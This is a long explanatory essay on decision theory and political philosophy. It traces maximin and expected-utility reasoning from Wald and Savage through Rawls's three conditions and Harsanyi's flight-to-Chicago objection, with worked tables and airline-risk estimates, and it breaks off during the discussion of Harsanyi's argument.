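# Harsanyi's objection to maximin reasoning, and whether Rawls's conditions for maximin hold for transformative AI

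## Maximin and expected utility before Rawls

The maximin rule is a principle of decision theory, the study of how a rational person chooses when outcomes are uncertain. A person who follows it chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is best. Statisticians adopted the rule in the 1940s. The philosopher John Rawls made it famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he used it to argue that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off group as much as possible. The economist John Harsanyi replied in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that the rule is irrational, since anyone who followed it would turn down an excellent job in another city because the flight there might crash. Rawls had recommended the rule only under special conditions, and much of the later argument is about when they hold. People deciding about transformative AI, meaning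 AI that would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, face the same question of whether to plan for the worst case or weigh it by its probability.

### Decision tables and the two rules

Decision theorists set out a choice as a table. The rows are the options. The columns are the states of the world, which are the facts that the chooser does not know and cannot control. Each cell holds the outcome of one option in one state. The statistician Leonard Savage, as Giocoli (2011) recounts in *From Wald to Savage*, explained the scheme in 1951 with a deliberately humble example, the decision whether to carry an umbrella. With illustrative numbers and a raincoat added, it looks like this:

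| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Carry an umbrella | 6 | 8 |
| Wear a raincoat | 6 | 7 |
| Take neither | 0 | 10 |

The numbers are utilities, which measure how good each outcome is for the chooser. Maximin uses only their order, so any other numbers in the same order would lead to the same choice. Expected utility is the average of an option's possible utilities, each weighted by its probability, so it also depends on the distances between utilities. The standard way to fix those distances, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s, is to look at the gambles a person will accept. Harsanyi gives the example of someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000. On his reading, that person assigns at least a thousand times as much utility to $1,000 as to $5.

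The worst outcomes are 6 with the umbrella, 6 with the raincoat and 0 with neither, so maximin rules out taking neither. It ranks the umbrella and the raincoat equally, even though the umbrella is never worse and is better on a dry day. A refinement called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst outcomes, here 8 against 7, and so picks the umbrella.

Ranking the options by expected utility requires a probability of rain. At 10 percent, the umbrella scores 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.8, the raincoat 6.9, and taking neither 9. At 50 percent, the scores are 7, 6.5 and 5, so the umbrella is best. If p is the probability of rain, the umbrella is worth 8 − 2p and taking neither is worth 10 − 10p. These are equal at the break-even probability, p = 1/4. Taking neither has the higher expected utility when p is lower than that, and the umbrella does when p is higher. Under maximin, the umbrella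 is the best choice at every value of p above zero.

Weather records can supply a decent value for p, but for many choices the chooser can list the outcomes without having well-founded probabilities for them. This is called deep uncertainty, or Knightian uncertainty, and in practice it comes in degrees. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, whose *Games and Decisions* (1957) Giocoli summarises, put risk, where the chooser knows the probabilities, at one end of a range and complete ignorance at the other. In between are the many cases where a person feels that one state is more plausible than another but cannot say by how much. Nobody in this history recommends maximin when the probabilities are known, as they are for a roulette wheel. The disagreement is over what to do when the chooser has no well-founded probabilities, and over whether that ever really happens.

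### From Wald to Savage

Abraham Wald, a mathematical statistician at Columbia University, proposed the rule for statistics in 1939 and developed it fully in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). The book treats the statistician as someone who has to act. One of its examples is a factory lot with an unknown proportion of defective units. Inspecting every unit costs too much, so the inspector draws a sample and then accepts or rejects the lot. Any procedure for doing this carries a risk, which Wald defines as the expected loss from a wrong decision plus the expected cost of sampling. The risk depends on the unknown proportion. An inspector with a probability distribution over the possible proportions could choose the procedure with the lowest average risk. Wald thought that in many problems no such distribution exists, or the experimenter does not know it, and for those he suggested the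 procedure with the smallest maximum risk. Statisticians call the rule "minimax" because they count losses where economists count gains, but the idea of guarding against the worst case is the same.

Wald gave little defence of the rule. He borrowed it from von Neumann's theory of two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Guarding against the worst makes sense in such a game because the opponent is trying to bring it about. Wald treated Nature as the opponent. He conceded that Nature can hardly be said to want to hurt the experimenter, but concluded that it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did. He also valued the rule because it was useful for proving theorems. One of his results, which matters for the later dispute, is that under general conditions the minimax choice is also the choice that someone using probabilities would make if those probabilities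 were the least favourable possible. In the umbrella table, the least favourable distribution makes rain certain, and someone certain of rain can do no better than to take the umbrella.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz also studied this gap. In 1951 he circulated papers on choices where the evidence is too sparse to assign any probabilities to the states, as *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) puts it. He proposed a generalisation of maximin that also gives some weight to the best outcome. Savage, who had worked with Wald during the war, reviewed Wald's book the same year. According to Giocoli, Savage called minimax the only rule as general as Bayes's to appear since 1763, but criticised it in the same review.

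Savage complained that Wald had failed to distinguish two rules. Maximin compares options by their worst outcomes. The other rule compares them by their largest possible loss, meaning the gap between what the chooser gets and the most that any option would have given in that state. If a soaking in the umbrella table had a utility of 5 instead of 0, maximin would still recommend the umbrella, because 6 is more than 5. But the maximum loss would be 2 from taking the umbrella (on a dry day, 8 where 10 was available) and 1 from taking neither (in the rain, 5 where 6 was available), so a person who minimises the maximum loss would leave the umbrella at home. This second rule is now known as minimax regret, and it is the one Savage was prepared to defend. He thought maximin, which Rawls took up twenty years later, was ultra-pessimistic, and said that nobody had offered a serious justification for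 it. He also pointed out that in some problems maximin would make evidence worthless, since no amount of observation would change what its follower did.

Savage defended the loss-based rule as a way for a group to reach a common decision, rather than as a rule for one person facing Nature. He held that a single person always has some opinion about how likely the states are, and so does not need minimax. But the members of a jury or a scientific community may hold many different opinions and have no agreed way to rank them. Minimising the largest loss that any member expects is then a sort of compromise.

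By this time there were several rules for choice without probabilities. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied them by listing properties that a sensible rule should have. Patrick Suppes (1955), in a review of *Decision Processes*, the 1954 volume that included a version of Milnor's work, reports that none of four leading rules has all these properties. The four were minimax, Hurwicz's rule, minimax regret, and Laplace's older principle, which treats all states as equally likely. In the same volume, Roy Radner and Jacob Marschak used a bet on a coin of unknown bias, which the player may watch for an odd number of tosses before betting, to show that some of these rules lead to counterintuitive choices. Harsanyi cites their note as evidence that maximin "and all its relatives" produce paradoxes, but Suppes describes it as directed only at Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret.

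The more serious challenge came from Savage's own book, *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which argued that a consistent person always has probabilities. Savage set out axioms for preferences among options. One requires that a person can rank all the options without going round in a circle. Another idea, the sure-thing principle, is that if you would not prefer one option to another either on learning that an event had happened or on learning that it had not, you should not prefer it now. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all the axioms chooses exactly as if maximising expected utility, with a definite probability for every state. These subjective probabilities measure the person's own confidence and can be inferred from their choices. Harsanyi gives the example of someone offered either $100 if an election candidate, X, wins or $100 if X loses. It would be silly to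 refuse both, since each is free. Someone who takes the first bet is treating X's chance of winning as at least one half, and someone who takes the second is treating it as at most one half.

The argument is powerful, but it depends on Savage's axioms, which Daniel Ellsberg challenged in 1961. *Risk, Ambiguity, and The Savage Axioms* describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet $100 on red than on black. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probabilities fit both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than black, and the second requires black to be more likely than red, since yellow wins in both bets. These people seem to be avoiding bets with unknown odds, which violates Savage's axioms. Their choices don't support maximin either, because all four bets can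 pay nothing, so a person who looks only at the worst payoff has no reason to prefer any of them.

### Was maximin ever the prevailing view?

Harsanyi writes that from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, the prevailing view of choice under uncertainty was maximin or some modification of it, and that expected utility took over after maximin's paradoxes became known. He had a stake in this account, because it makes Rawls appear to be reviving a discarded theory.

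Giocoli's history partly supports him. Savage regarded minimax as central to the new statistics in 1951, but in 1961 he called it an acknowledged failure that had disappointed those who once hoped it would give an almost universal answer. However, the early enthusiasm came from a circle around Wald, and Wald himself was half-hearted. The school of Ronald Fisher, the most prominent statistician of the time, rejected treating statistics as decision-making at all.

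The turning point was also less clear-cut than Harsanyi suggests. Savage's 1954 book still recommended minimax as a rule of thumb, both for groups that disagree and for individuals whose probabilities are too vague to use, and Giocoli judges that expected utility with subjective probabilities was far from dominant even in 1957. In his preface to the new edition of *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), dated June 1971, Savage allowed that his conclusions might be controversial and said only that "a number of statisticians" shared them. Harsanyi may well have been right about economists by 1975, but a careful reader of this literature in the 1960s, when Rawls was writing his book, could reasonably have thought the question open.

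### Two versions of the original position

While the statisticians argued, Harsanyi had put expected utility to work in ethics. In two papers of 1953 and 1955 he asked what separates a moral judgement about society from a selfish preference. A rich man who prefers capitalism because it keeps him rich is expressing a preference. He would be making a moral judgement, Harsanyi proposed, if he chose between social systems without knowing his place in either, on the assumption that he had the same chance of being anyone at all. In a society of n people with utilities u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, each place then has probability 1/n, and his expected utility is

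(1/n)u₁ + (1/n)u₂ + … + (1/n)uₙ = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n,

which is the average utility of the society. A self-interested person who maximises expected utility under these conditions will therefore always pick the society with the highest average. Harsanyi had derived a form of utilitarianism from a theory of rational choice. The step does require a common scale for different people's utilities. Harsanyi asks the chooser to imagine taking on each person's tastes along with that person's circumstances, so that a lover of fish and a hater of fish each get their own score for the same dinner.

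Rawls arrived at a similar thought experiment in papers of 1957 and 1958, and later called it the original position, a name now used for both versions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes how he imagined people agreeing on the principles of justice for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about psychology, economics and the natural sciences, but not their own class, race, sex, talents or religion, or what they value in life. Rawls's version involves an agreement among free and equal people that binds them all, rather than one person's choice, as in Harsanyi's.

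The bigger difference is over probabilities. According to Harsanyi, Rawls grants that people in complete ignorance should assign equal probabilities if they want to use probabilities at all. But he denies that they should use any, because the parties have no empirical evidence to base them on. Suppose they must choose between a society of three people with utilities 2, 8 and 11 and another with 4, 5 and 6. Harsanyi's chooser computes averages of 7 and 5 and takes the first. A party who follows maximin compares the lowest utilities, 2 and 4, and takes the second. (Rawls measures people's positions by all-purpose means such as income and wealth rather than by utility, but the comparison works the same way.) Applied to whole societies, maximin yields Rawls's difference principle, which judges institutions by how well the worst-off group does under them. If the worst-off do equally well in two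 societies, Rawls compares the second-worst-off, as leximin directs.

Excluding probabilities is not enough to justify Rawls's use of maximin, however. Milnor had compared four rules for choosing without probabilities, and one of them, Laplace's, gives Harsanyi's answer. Rawls needed a further reason for the parties to focus on the worst position, and in 1971 he offered one in the form of three conditions.

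## Rawls in 1971: three conditions for the maximin rule

Rawls introduces the maximin rule in section 26 of *A Theory of Justice*, where he argues that people in the original position would choose his two principles of justice. The first principle gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second allows economic inequalities only if they satisfy the difference principle and the better positions are open to everyone on fair terms. Liberty has priority, so no economic gain can justify giving up any of it. The main rival is the principle of average utility, which Harsanyi had defended, and Rawls suggests that maximin is useful for organising the case against it. He says his two principles are the ones a person would choose if an enemy were to assign their place in society.

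Wald had defended the rule by treating Nature as an opponent, but Rawls doesn't. The parties have no enemy, and he says that they should not reason from false premises. He also says that maximin is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty". That was in 1971, and Harsanyi wrote his review in May 1973, so the restriction was not a concession to him. For Rawls, maximin is a rule of thumb for special circumstances. He takes his account of those circumstances from *Probability and Profit* (1965), a book by the economist William Fellner:

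1. The chooser cannot know how likely the outcomes are, or can only make very insecure estimates. Maximin ignores probabilities, so there has to be a good reason for ignoring them.
2. The chooser cares very little, if at all, about getting more than the minimum that maximin secures. Rawls later named this minimum the guaranteeable level.
3. The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

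Rawls says the conditions work best together, and that the clearest case for maximin is one where all three hold to the highest degree. He does not say what to do when they hold only in part.

Mandle (2015), in *Maximin rule of choice*, points out that the veil of ignorance hides even the parties' own attitudes to risk, so Rawls has to show that their situation would make anyone cautious. Mandle is correcting some readers' assumption that Rawls simply stipulates that the parties are extremely cautious.

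### The gain-and-loss table

Rawls illustrates the rule with three possible decisions and three possible circumstances. The entries are gains and losses in hundreds of dollars.

| | c1 | c2 | c3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| d2 | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| d3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

The worst outcomes of d1, d2 and d3 are a loss of $700, a loss of $800 and a gain of $500, so maximin picks d3. But choosing d3 doesn't take much pessimism. If the three circumstances are equally likely, the expected gain from d3 is ($500 + $600 + $800)/3, or about $633, against about $433 for each of the others. Minimax regret also picks d3, because it falls short of the best available result by at most $600 (in c3, $800 instead of $1,400), while d1 and d2 can fall short by $1,200 and $1,300. Hurwicz's rule picks d3 too, unless it puts less than about a third of the weight on the worst outcome. The example explains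 how maximin works but gives no reason to prefer it to any of the other rules Milnor compared.

The rules come apart when c1 is unlikely. Let p be its probability, and suppose that c2 and c3 are equally likely otherwise. The expected gains are then:

- d1: −7p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 17p
- d2: −8p + 10.5(1 − p) = 10.5 − 18.5p
- d3: 5p + 7(1 − p) = 7 − 2p

d2 has a higher expected gain than d3 when p is below 7/33, or about 21 percent. If c1 had a one-in-a-million chance, the expected gain would be about $1,050 for d2 and $700 for d3, but d3 would still be the maximin choice.

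These sums are in money, and Rawls points out that expected money and expected utility can favour different options. The parties, who don't know what they value in life, cannot calculate utilities and have to compare amounts of what he calls primary goods, such as income. Hubin (1980), in *Minimizing Maximin*, shows how much this matters. He imagines someone who needs 5 and gets very little from anything more, as Rawls's condition about the minimum requires, and rewrites the table in utilities. The last column adds the average of c2 and c3:

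| | c1 | c2 | c3 | Average of c2 and c3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | −7 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| d2 | −8 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.55 |
| d3 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 5.2 |

Now d3 is almost as good as the others in c2 and c3, and far better in c1. Hubin calls this quasi-dominance. An umbrella that is never worse than a raincoat and sometimes better dominates it, so we can choose the umbrella without knowing any probabilities. But a quasi-dominant option is slightly worse in some circumstances, so, as Hubin notes, choosing it is sensible only if the bad circumstance has more than a negligible chance of happening.

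With c2 and c3 again equally likely, d2 beats d3 only when p is below about 2.6 percent. If the losses were a hundred times as bad, at −700 and −800, the break-even probability would be about 0.04 percent. Caring little about extra gains and fearing terrible losses both lower the break-even probability, and someone with very poor estimates may be unable to tell whether p is above or below it. This is a good case for d3, but a believer in expected utility can accept it too, and Harsanyi would argue that maximin is sensible only where it roughly agrees with expected utility.

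### Whether the parties meet the conditions

Rawls claims that the original position meets all three conditions to a very high degree. The case is strongest for ignorance of probabilities, because the veil hides even what kind of society the parties live in. The parties also can't list the possible circumstances or foresee what each option would bring, so they know even less than the table suggests. For this reason Rawls speaks only of an analogy with the maximin rule. Mandle adds that the parties are choosing principles rather than institutions, so they can hardly say what the social positions will be, let alone how likely they are to occupy each one.

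But ignorance alone does not favour maximin over the other rules for choosing without probabilities. To these Hubin adds "maximax", which picks the option with the best possible outcome. Rawls has to explain why pessimism is more reasonable than optimism, so his argument depends on the other two conditions.

Rawls argues that the two principles guarantee a satisfactory minimum if they are workable and reasonably efficient, and that there may then be little reason to try for more. Much of the rest of the book is meant to show that they are. He also relies on the priority of liberty. If the parties would never exchange equal liberties for economic gains, they will not want to risk those liberties for higher average utility.

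This is more convincing for liberty than for income. Hubin calculates that for the parties to be almost indifferent to any gain above the minimum, however large, each increase in income would have to be worth at least as much as all later increases put together. He finds this absurd at any reasonable minimum. Most Americans already have far more than they strictly need, yet they consider a $5,000 raise clearly better than a $500 one. Rawls could set the minimum high enough that people stop caring about further gains, but then he could no longer assume that a just society can provide it for everyone. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* argues similarly that a society can be efficient and still be poor, as Prussia was under Frederick William I, and that the parties have no idea whether theirs will be poor.

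Even if maximin secures a satisfactory minimum, other rules can secure it too. Hubin discusses a 1973 proposal by the philosopher R. M. Hare that the parties could guarantee everyone the minimum and maximise utility above it. They would not need to know where the minimum lies, because legislators could set it later. For example, d3 has payoffs of 5, 6 and 8, and a new option with payoffs of 5, 5 and 36 would also secure 5. Rawls breaks ties by comparing the next-worst outcomes, so he has to prefer d3, whose next-worst payoff is 6 instead of 5, and give up the chance of 36. A person who cared very little about anything above 5 would have no reason to do that. Hubin concludes that Rawls's reasons for maximin must lie elsewhere. I think it is hard to avoid at least the weaker conclusion that this condition cannot support the whole difference principle.

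The remaining condition concerns outcomes that the parties could hardly accept. Rawls observes that average utility might, in some circumstances, justify slavery, serfdom or other serious violations of liberty for the sake of greater benefits to others. He doesn't consider whether it really would, or how likely those circumstances are, because the possibility is enough for his argument. In section 29 he adds that the agreement is final, so the parties must be able to keep it whatever position they end up in. Someone who gambled with their liberty and lost might be unable to. This is a serious reason to reject average utility without a guaranteed minimum, but it has much less force against Hare's proposal, provided that the minimum includes the basic liberties.

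### Rawls's counterexample to his own rule

Towards the end of section 26, Rawls raises an awkward case. The difference principle could forbid a billion-dollar gain for better-off people because the worst-off would lose a penny, and permit the same gain if the worst-off stood to get a penny more. He compares this to a difficulty with maximin, which he presents as a series of tables, one for each whole number n:

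| | Bad state | Good state |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 0 | n |
| Second row | 1/n | 1 |

The worst outcome is 0 in the first row and 1/n in the second, so maximin picks the second row for every n. Suppose that n is 100 and the units are again hundreds of dollars. The follower of maximin gets $1 instead of nothing in the bad state, and $100 instead of $10,000 in the good one. If q is the probability of the bad state, the first row has the higher expected gain whenever

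(1 − q)n > q/n + (1 − q), or q < n(n − 1)/(n(n − 1) + 1).

The threshold is 67 percent when n is 2, 98.9 percent when n is 10, and about 99.99 percent when n is 100. Rawls accepts that at some point, as n increases, it becomes irrational not to take the first row.

Rawls's three conditions exclude most of these tables. When n is large, 1/n is almost the same as 0, so either 0 is tolerable and the first row carries no intolerable risk, or 0 is intolerable and 1/n is hardly a satisfactory minimum. But the difference principle contains no such conditions. Once the parties have adopted it, it applies to every choice between basic institutions, even when the worst-off stand to lose only a penny.

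Rawls instead answers that such cases do not arise, because justice does not involve handing out arbitrary amounts of money. In a society with equal liberties and open positions, higher rewards for the better-off pay for training and encourage better work, which improves the prospects of the worst-off, at least up to a point. Competition and education keep the remaining inequalities fairly small.

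The economist Kenneth Arrow, in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973), says that the supposed harmony of interests "seems clearly false", since a government can cut welfare payments and taxes on high incomes at the same time. He also describes medical procedures that maximin would apparently require, even though they barely keep people alive, with little satisfaction, and cost so much that they reduce everyone else to poverty. Arrow adds that if everyone's prospects did rise together, maximin and utilitarianism would recommend the same policies, so Rawls would have no dispute with utilitarians.

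The tax example is not decisive, because Rawls says only that interests move together up to a point, and under the difference principle a society stops at that point. Rawls draws the prospects of the worst-off as a smooth curve that rises and then falls as the better-off gain. Any such curve is almost flat near its top. Suppose that the worst-off have an income of 20 − (x − 60)²/100, in thousands of dollars, where x is the income of the better-off. The worst-off do best when x is 60. Raising x by $1,000 from there costs them $10, and raising it by $100 costs them ten cents. The difference principle forbids both changes. Rawls may well be right that no real society could trade a penny for a billion dollars, but his own curve gives us reason to expect trades at a hundred or a thousand to one.

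His answer is also in tension with his criticism of utilitarians. When utilitarians say that slavery would never in fact maximise happiness, Rawls replies that the parties would rather secure their liberties directly than let them depend on speculative calculations. Yet he relies on economic and psychological facts to argue that the counterexample to his own view would not arise in practice. He admits that both theories rely on general facts, and claims only that his relies on them less.

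### Against equal probabilities

Harsanyi's chooser deals with ignorance by assuming an equal chance of being anyone. In section 28, Rawls traces this assumption to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason. He gives Laplace's example of two urns with different proportions of black and red balls. Someone about to draw from one urn, without knowing which, should begin by giving each a probability of one half.

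Rawls sees the principle's appeal, since it excludes no possibility in advance and new evidence will correct a bad starting point. But it treats someone who knows nothing about a coin like someone with plenty of evidence that the coin is fair. The people who avoided Ellsberg's unknown odds would not accept that. In the original position, the parties also get no new evidence before they make their one, permanent choice.

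He therefore explicitly assumes that the parties disregard probabilities that come largely or solely from this principle. He holds that a rational person needs some basis in particular facts for probability judgments. That basis need not be observed frequencies, and he even thinks that Bayesians have "a strong case" for using hunches systematically. His claim that Bayesians do not dispute the need for objective grounds is more doubtful, since Savage's axioms require only consistent preferences. Harsanyi complains that Rawls never tries to refute the Bayesian arguments for subjective probabilities.

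Rawls considers what could give the parties objective grounds for assuming equal chances. The economist Francis Edgeworth had argued that self-interested people would accept utility as a political standard because their gains and losses would even out over many decisions. Rawls replies that this would require each decision to have small and fairly independent effects, and people to move between social positions more or less at random. Real decisions often don't meet these conditions. For example, if a country abolishes its tariffs on imported food to help industrial workers, the landed classes may be permanently worse off.

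Rawls also makes the moral argument that the parties' descendants will have to live with the choice, and that people are more reluctant to take great risks for their descendants than for themselves. Harsanyi replies that anyone who was not the worst-off person could complain that an ancestor's excessive concern for the worst-off had denied them a life-saving drug or a higher education. He adds that equal chances need not be an estimate, because they can express the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight. This avoids Rawls's demand for evidence, but it makes the equal chances a moral premise, which Rawls can reject on moral grounds, rather than something that rationality alone requires of an ignorant person.

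Arrow finds two arguments for maximin in Rawls. The first is that people should be very cautious when a whole life is at stake. Arrow replies that the utilities Harsanyi uses already reflect people's aversion to risk. The second is that the probabilities are ill-defined. Arrow takes no side on this argument, and says the controversy over whether probabilities can express every kind of uncertainty is recurrent and unresolved.

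Rawls says it is unreasonable to trust insecure probabilities in a fundamental decision "unless there is no other way out". The parties can ignore such probabilities because one of their options guarantees a minimum they can live with. If every option carried a grave risk, Rawls's objection to using poor estimates would be much weaker.

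## Harsanyi's objection: the flight to Chicago

In his 1975 reply to Rawls, Harsanyi calls *A Theory of Justice* an important book, and then attacks the decision rule at its centre with an example from everyday life. Suppose you live in New York City and get two job offers at once. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York. The other is a very interesting, well-paid job in Chicago, but it starts the next day, so you would have to fly there, and there is a very small chance that the plane will crash and kill you. The choice looks like this:

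| | The plane crashes | The plane does not crash |
|---|---|---|
| Take the New York job | You have a poor job but stay alive | You have a poor job but stay alive |
| Take the Chicago job | You die | You have an excellent job and stay alive |

The worst outcome of taking the New York job is a poor job, and the worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death. Under maximin, you should therefore stay in New York, however unlikely the crash is and however much you want to go to Chicago. Harsanyi calls this highly irrational. He adds that people who took the rule seriously could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married, because a car might hit them, the bridge might collapse or the marriage might be a disaster.

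### How small the risk is

Harsanyi gives no numbers, but they are easy to add. Let the Chicago job have a utility of 1, death a utility of 0, and the New York job a utility of v, somewhere in between. If p is the probability of a crash, the expected utility of taking the Chicago job is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p.

The New York job is worth v whatever happens to the plane. So flying has the higher expected utility when p is below the break-even probability, 1 − v. If v is 0.999, the break-even probability is 1 in 1,000.

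In the standard way of measuring utility, v depends on the gambles you would accept. A v of 0.999 means you would accept a risk of death of up to 1 in 1,000 to get the better job. Someone with small children might have a v of 0.99999, so their break-even probability would be 1 in 100,000.

Arnold Barnett, a professor of management science at MIT, has spent decades estimating the actual risk of dying on a flight. His main measure is the chance that a passenger who picks a flight at random will be killed. He prefers this to deaths per hour in the air because most accidents happen near take-off or landing, so a long flight is about as risky as a short one. A crash that kills a fifth of the passengers counts as 0.2 of a crash with no survivors. In *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000), Barnett and Alexander Wang count 44.7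 million flights by the main US domestic airlines between 1987 and 1996. Passengers died in 15 accidents, which together count as 6.63 crashes with no survivors, or a risk of about 1 in 6.5 million per flight.

Barnett and Mary Higgins put the risk of death on US airlines between 1967 and 1976 at 1 in 2.3 million per flight, according to Reason's *Safe Passage* (1990). This is the figure closest to Harsanyi's flight. Barnett's *How Safe Is It To Fly?* (2019) gives later figures for the US and earlier ones for rich countries as a group. MIT News reports his worldwide estimates in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. The last column of the table shows how much life, on average, each risk takes from a person who would otherwise live another 40 years.

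| | Chance of death | Average loss of life |
|---|---|---|
| US airlines, 1967–76 | 1 in 2.3 million | 9 minutes |
| Airlines of rich countries, 1970–79 | 1 in 1 million | 21 minutes |
| All airlines, 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 | 1 hour |
| US airlines, 2007–15 | 1 in 56.1 million | 23 seconds |
| All airlines, 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million | 92 seconds |
| Safest countries, including the US, 2018–22 | 1 in 80 million | 16 seconds |

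(The figures for all airlines and for the safest countries are per passenger boarding rather than per flight, which makes little difference here.)

When Harsanyi was writing, the risk was about 1/2,300 of the break-even probability for someone with a v of 0.999. To refuse the flight on expected-utility grounds, you would need a v above 0.9999995, which means you would not give up nine minutes of your life for an excellent job.

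These estimates are less precise than they look, because fatal crashes are so rare that a single one can change a year's figure. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, puts the worldwide risk at 0.17 per million flights in 2025, almost three times the 0.06 of the year before, and attributes the increase to a small number of accidents. In North America the risk rose from zero to 0.21. But this imprecision doesn't affect the choice, because even if the estimate for 1967–76 were a thousand times too low, the true risk would be 1 in 2,300, and someone with a v of 0.999 should still fly.

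This is also why the flight fits Rawls's three conditions poorly. The probability doesn't have to be exact to be reliable enough for this decision. You badly want to improve on the guaranteeable level, a poor job in New York. Only the condition about intolerable outcomes holds. Rawls had already said that maximin is not a suitable guide in general, so he could agree with everything Harsanyi says about the flight.

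Other rules that ignore probabilities have the same problem. With v at 0.999, minimax regret also keeps you in New York, because the most you can lose by staying is 0.001 and the most you can lose by flying is 0.999. Hurwicz's rule does too, unless it gives less than 0.1 percent of the weight to the worst outcome. Even Laplace's rule, which treats all states as equally likely, keeps you in New York, since it gives the flight an expected utility of only 0.5. Harsanyi uses equal probabilities in his own version of the original position, but he would presumably say they are meant for people with no evidence, unlike airline passengers. Rawls can defend maximin in the same way. The flight example is a strong objection to ignoring good evidence about probabilities, but it is much weaker evidence about which rule to use when there is none.

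### Continuity

Harsanyi's basic objection to maximin is that it violates continuity, the requirement that a better prize can outweigh a small enough chance of a terrible outcome. Stefánsson states this requirement exactly in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*. For any three outcomes A, B and C, where A is better than B and B is better than C, there must be some probability s, above 0 and below 1, at which a rational person is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability s and C otherwise.

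Let A be the Chicago job, B the New York job and C death. For someone who maximises expected utility, s is v. For someone who follows maximin, there is no such s. Whenever s is below 1, the worst outcome of the gamble is death, so B is better, whether the risk of a crash is 1 in 10 or 1 in a billion. When s is 1, the gamble is just the Chicago job, so A is better. The preference switches from B to A without passing through indifference.

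The calculation with v therefore assumes continuity. A follower of maximin would refuse the gamble at every s below 1, so v would have to be 1. But that would make the New York job as good as the Chicago job, and they agree that it isn't.

Many people doubt that continuity always holds. Stefánsson mentions an example from Luce and Raiffa in which B is a life with a high level of well-being, A is only marginally better, and C involves your death. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, formally state the view that no chance of the slight improvement, however high, is worth any risk of the worst outcome. A common reply is that people take such risks all the time. Someone who drops a £5 note while crossing a street may well go back for it, even though a car might kill them. But Stefánsson points out that the danger may not occur to them, and that even if it does, their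 willingness to take the risk does not show that refusing would be irrational.

He has a better argument for people who care about something that comes in small amounts, such as income. Length of life also comes in small amounts, so we can apply the argument to the flight:

1. You would accept some chance of losing one day of your life in return for a chance at the Chicago job.
2. If the possible loss were two days instead of one, a lower chance of losing them would make up for the difference.
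3. The same is true of a third day, a fourth day, and so on. After about 14,600 steps, the possible loss is the whole of your remaining 40 years.
4. The chance has become smaller at each step but has never reached zero. So there is some chance of dying tomorrow that you would accept for the Chicago job.

To resist this, you have to say that at some point one more lost day is so bad that no reduction in its probability could make up for it. Stefánsson shows that a person can say this consistently by treating every outcome below some threshold as a catastrophe. It is hard to see where the threshold would be for lost days, although one may be easier to defend for other outcomes. One of Stefánsson's examples is an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, which a planner might refuse to risk to give one person an extra minute of happy life.

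Stefánsson also describes a compromise view that a risk of catastrophe is worth taking for a large enough improvement but never for a slight one. Someone with this view could take the job in Chicago and leave the £5 note in the road. Maximin is more extreme because it rules out the risk however large the improvement. Since the Chicago job is excellent, Harsanyi's example counts against maximin but doesn't show that continuity holds for slight gains. Continuity alone also doesn't require anyone to maximise expected utility, since other rules satisfy it.

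### Whether every choice reveals a probability

A defender of maximin can answer that the chooser often has no probabilities to use. Harsanyi replies that nobody can avoid using them, at least implicitly, and illustrates this with two $100 bets, one that candidate X will win an election and one that X will lose.

Your choice between the bets only shows whether your probability for X winning is above or below one half. To narrow it down, Harsanyi could compare the bets with draws from an urn. For example, if you would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 45 red balls in 100 than on X winning, your probability for X winning is at most 45 percent. But if you would also rather bet on the urn than on X losing, your probability for X losing is at most 45 percent, so your probability for X winning is at least 55 percent. No single probability fits both choices, although each choice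 fits some probability on its own. Most people's choices in Ellsberg's experiment follow the same pattern. The bets therefore show that we can describe any one choice as if it were based on a probability, which is much weaker than showing that the chooser has one.

It is also unclear what we can learn about someone who follows maximin from their choice between the bets. Both bets can pay nothing, so maximin ranks them equally, and a person who takes the bet on X may have picked it at random.

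Harsanyi would say that people with inconsistent choices are irrational because they violate the postulates behind expected utility. He quotes two of these: Savage's requirement that preferences not be circular, and the requirement that a more valuable prize be preferred to a less valuable one at the same probability. Maximin satisfies the first, since it ranks options by a single number. It violates the second when the worst outcomes are equal, because it then ranks a half chance of $100 and a half chance of $90 equally. Leximin ranks the chance of $100 higher, so it satisfies both. The case against leximin therefore has to rest on the remaining postulates, which Harsanyi describes as "somewhat more technical, but … equally compelling". These include the kind of continuity requirement that a defender of leximin would reject.

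### Whether maximin treats the worst case as nearly certain

Harsanyi then argues that someone who follows maximin behaves as if the worst possibility had a probability of one, or nearly one. In the original position, this would mean being almost sure of ending up as the worst-off person in society, and he sees no rational justification for that.

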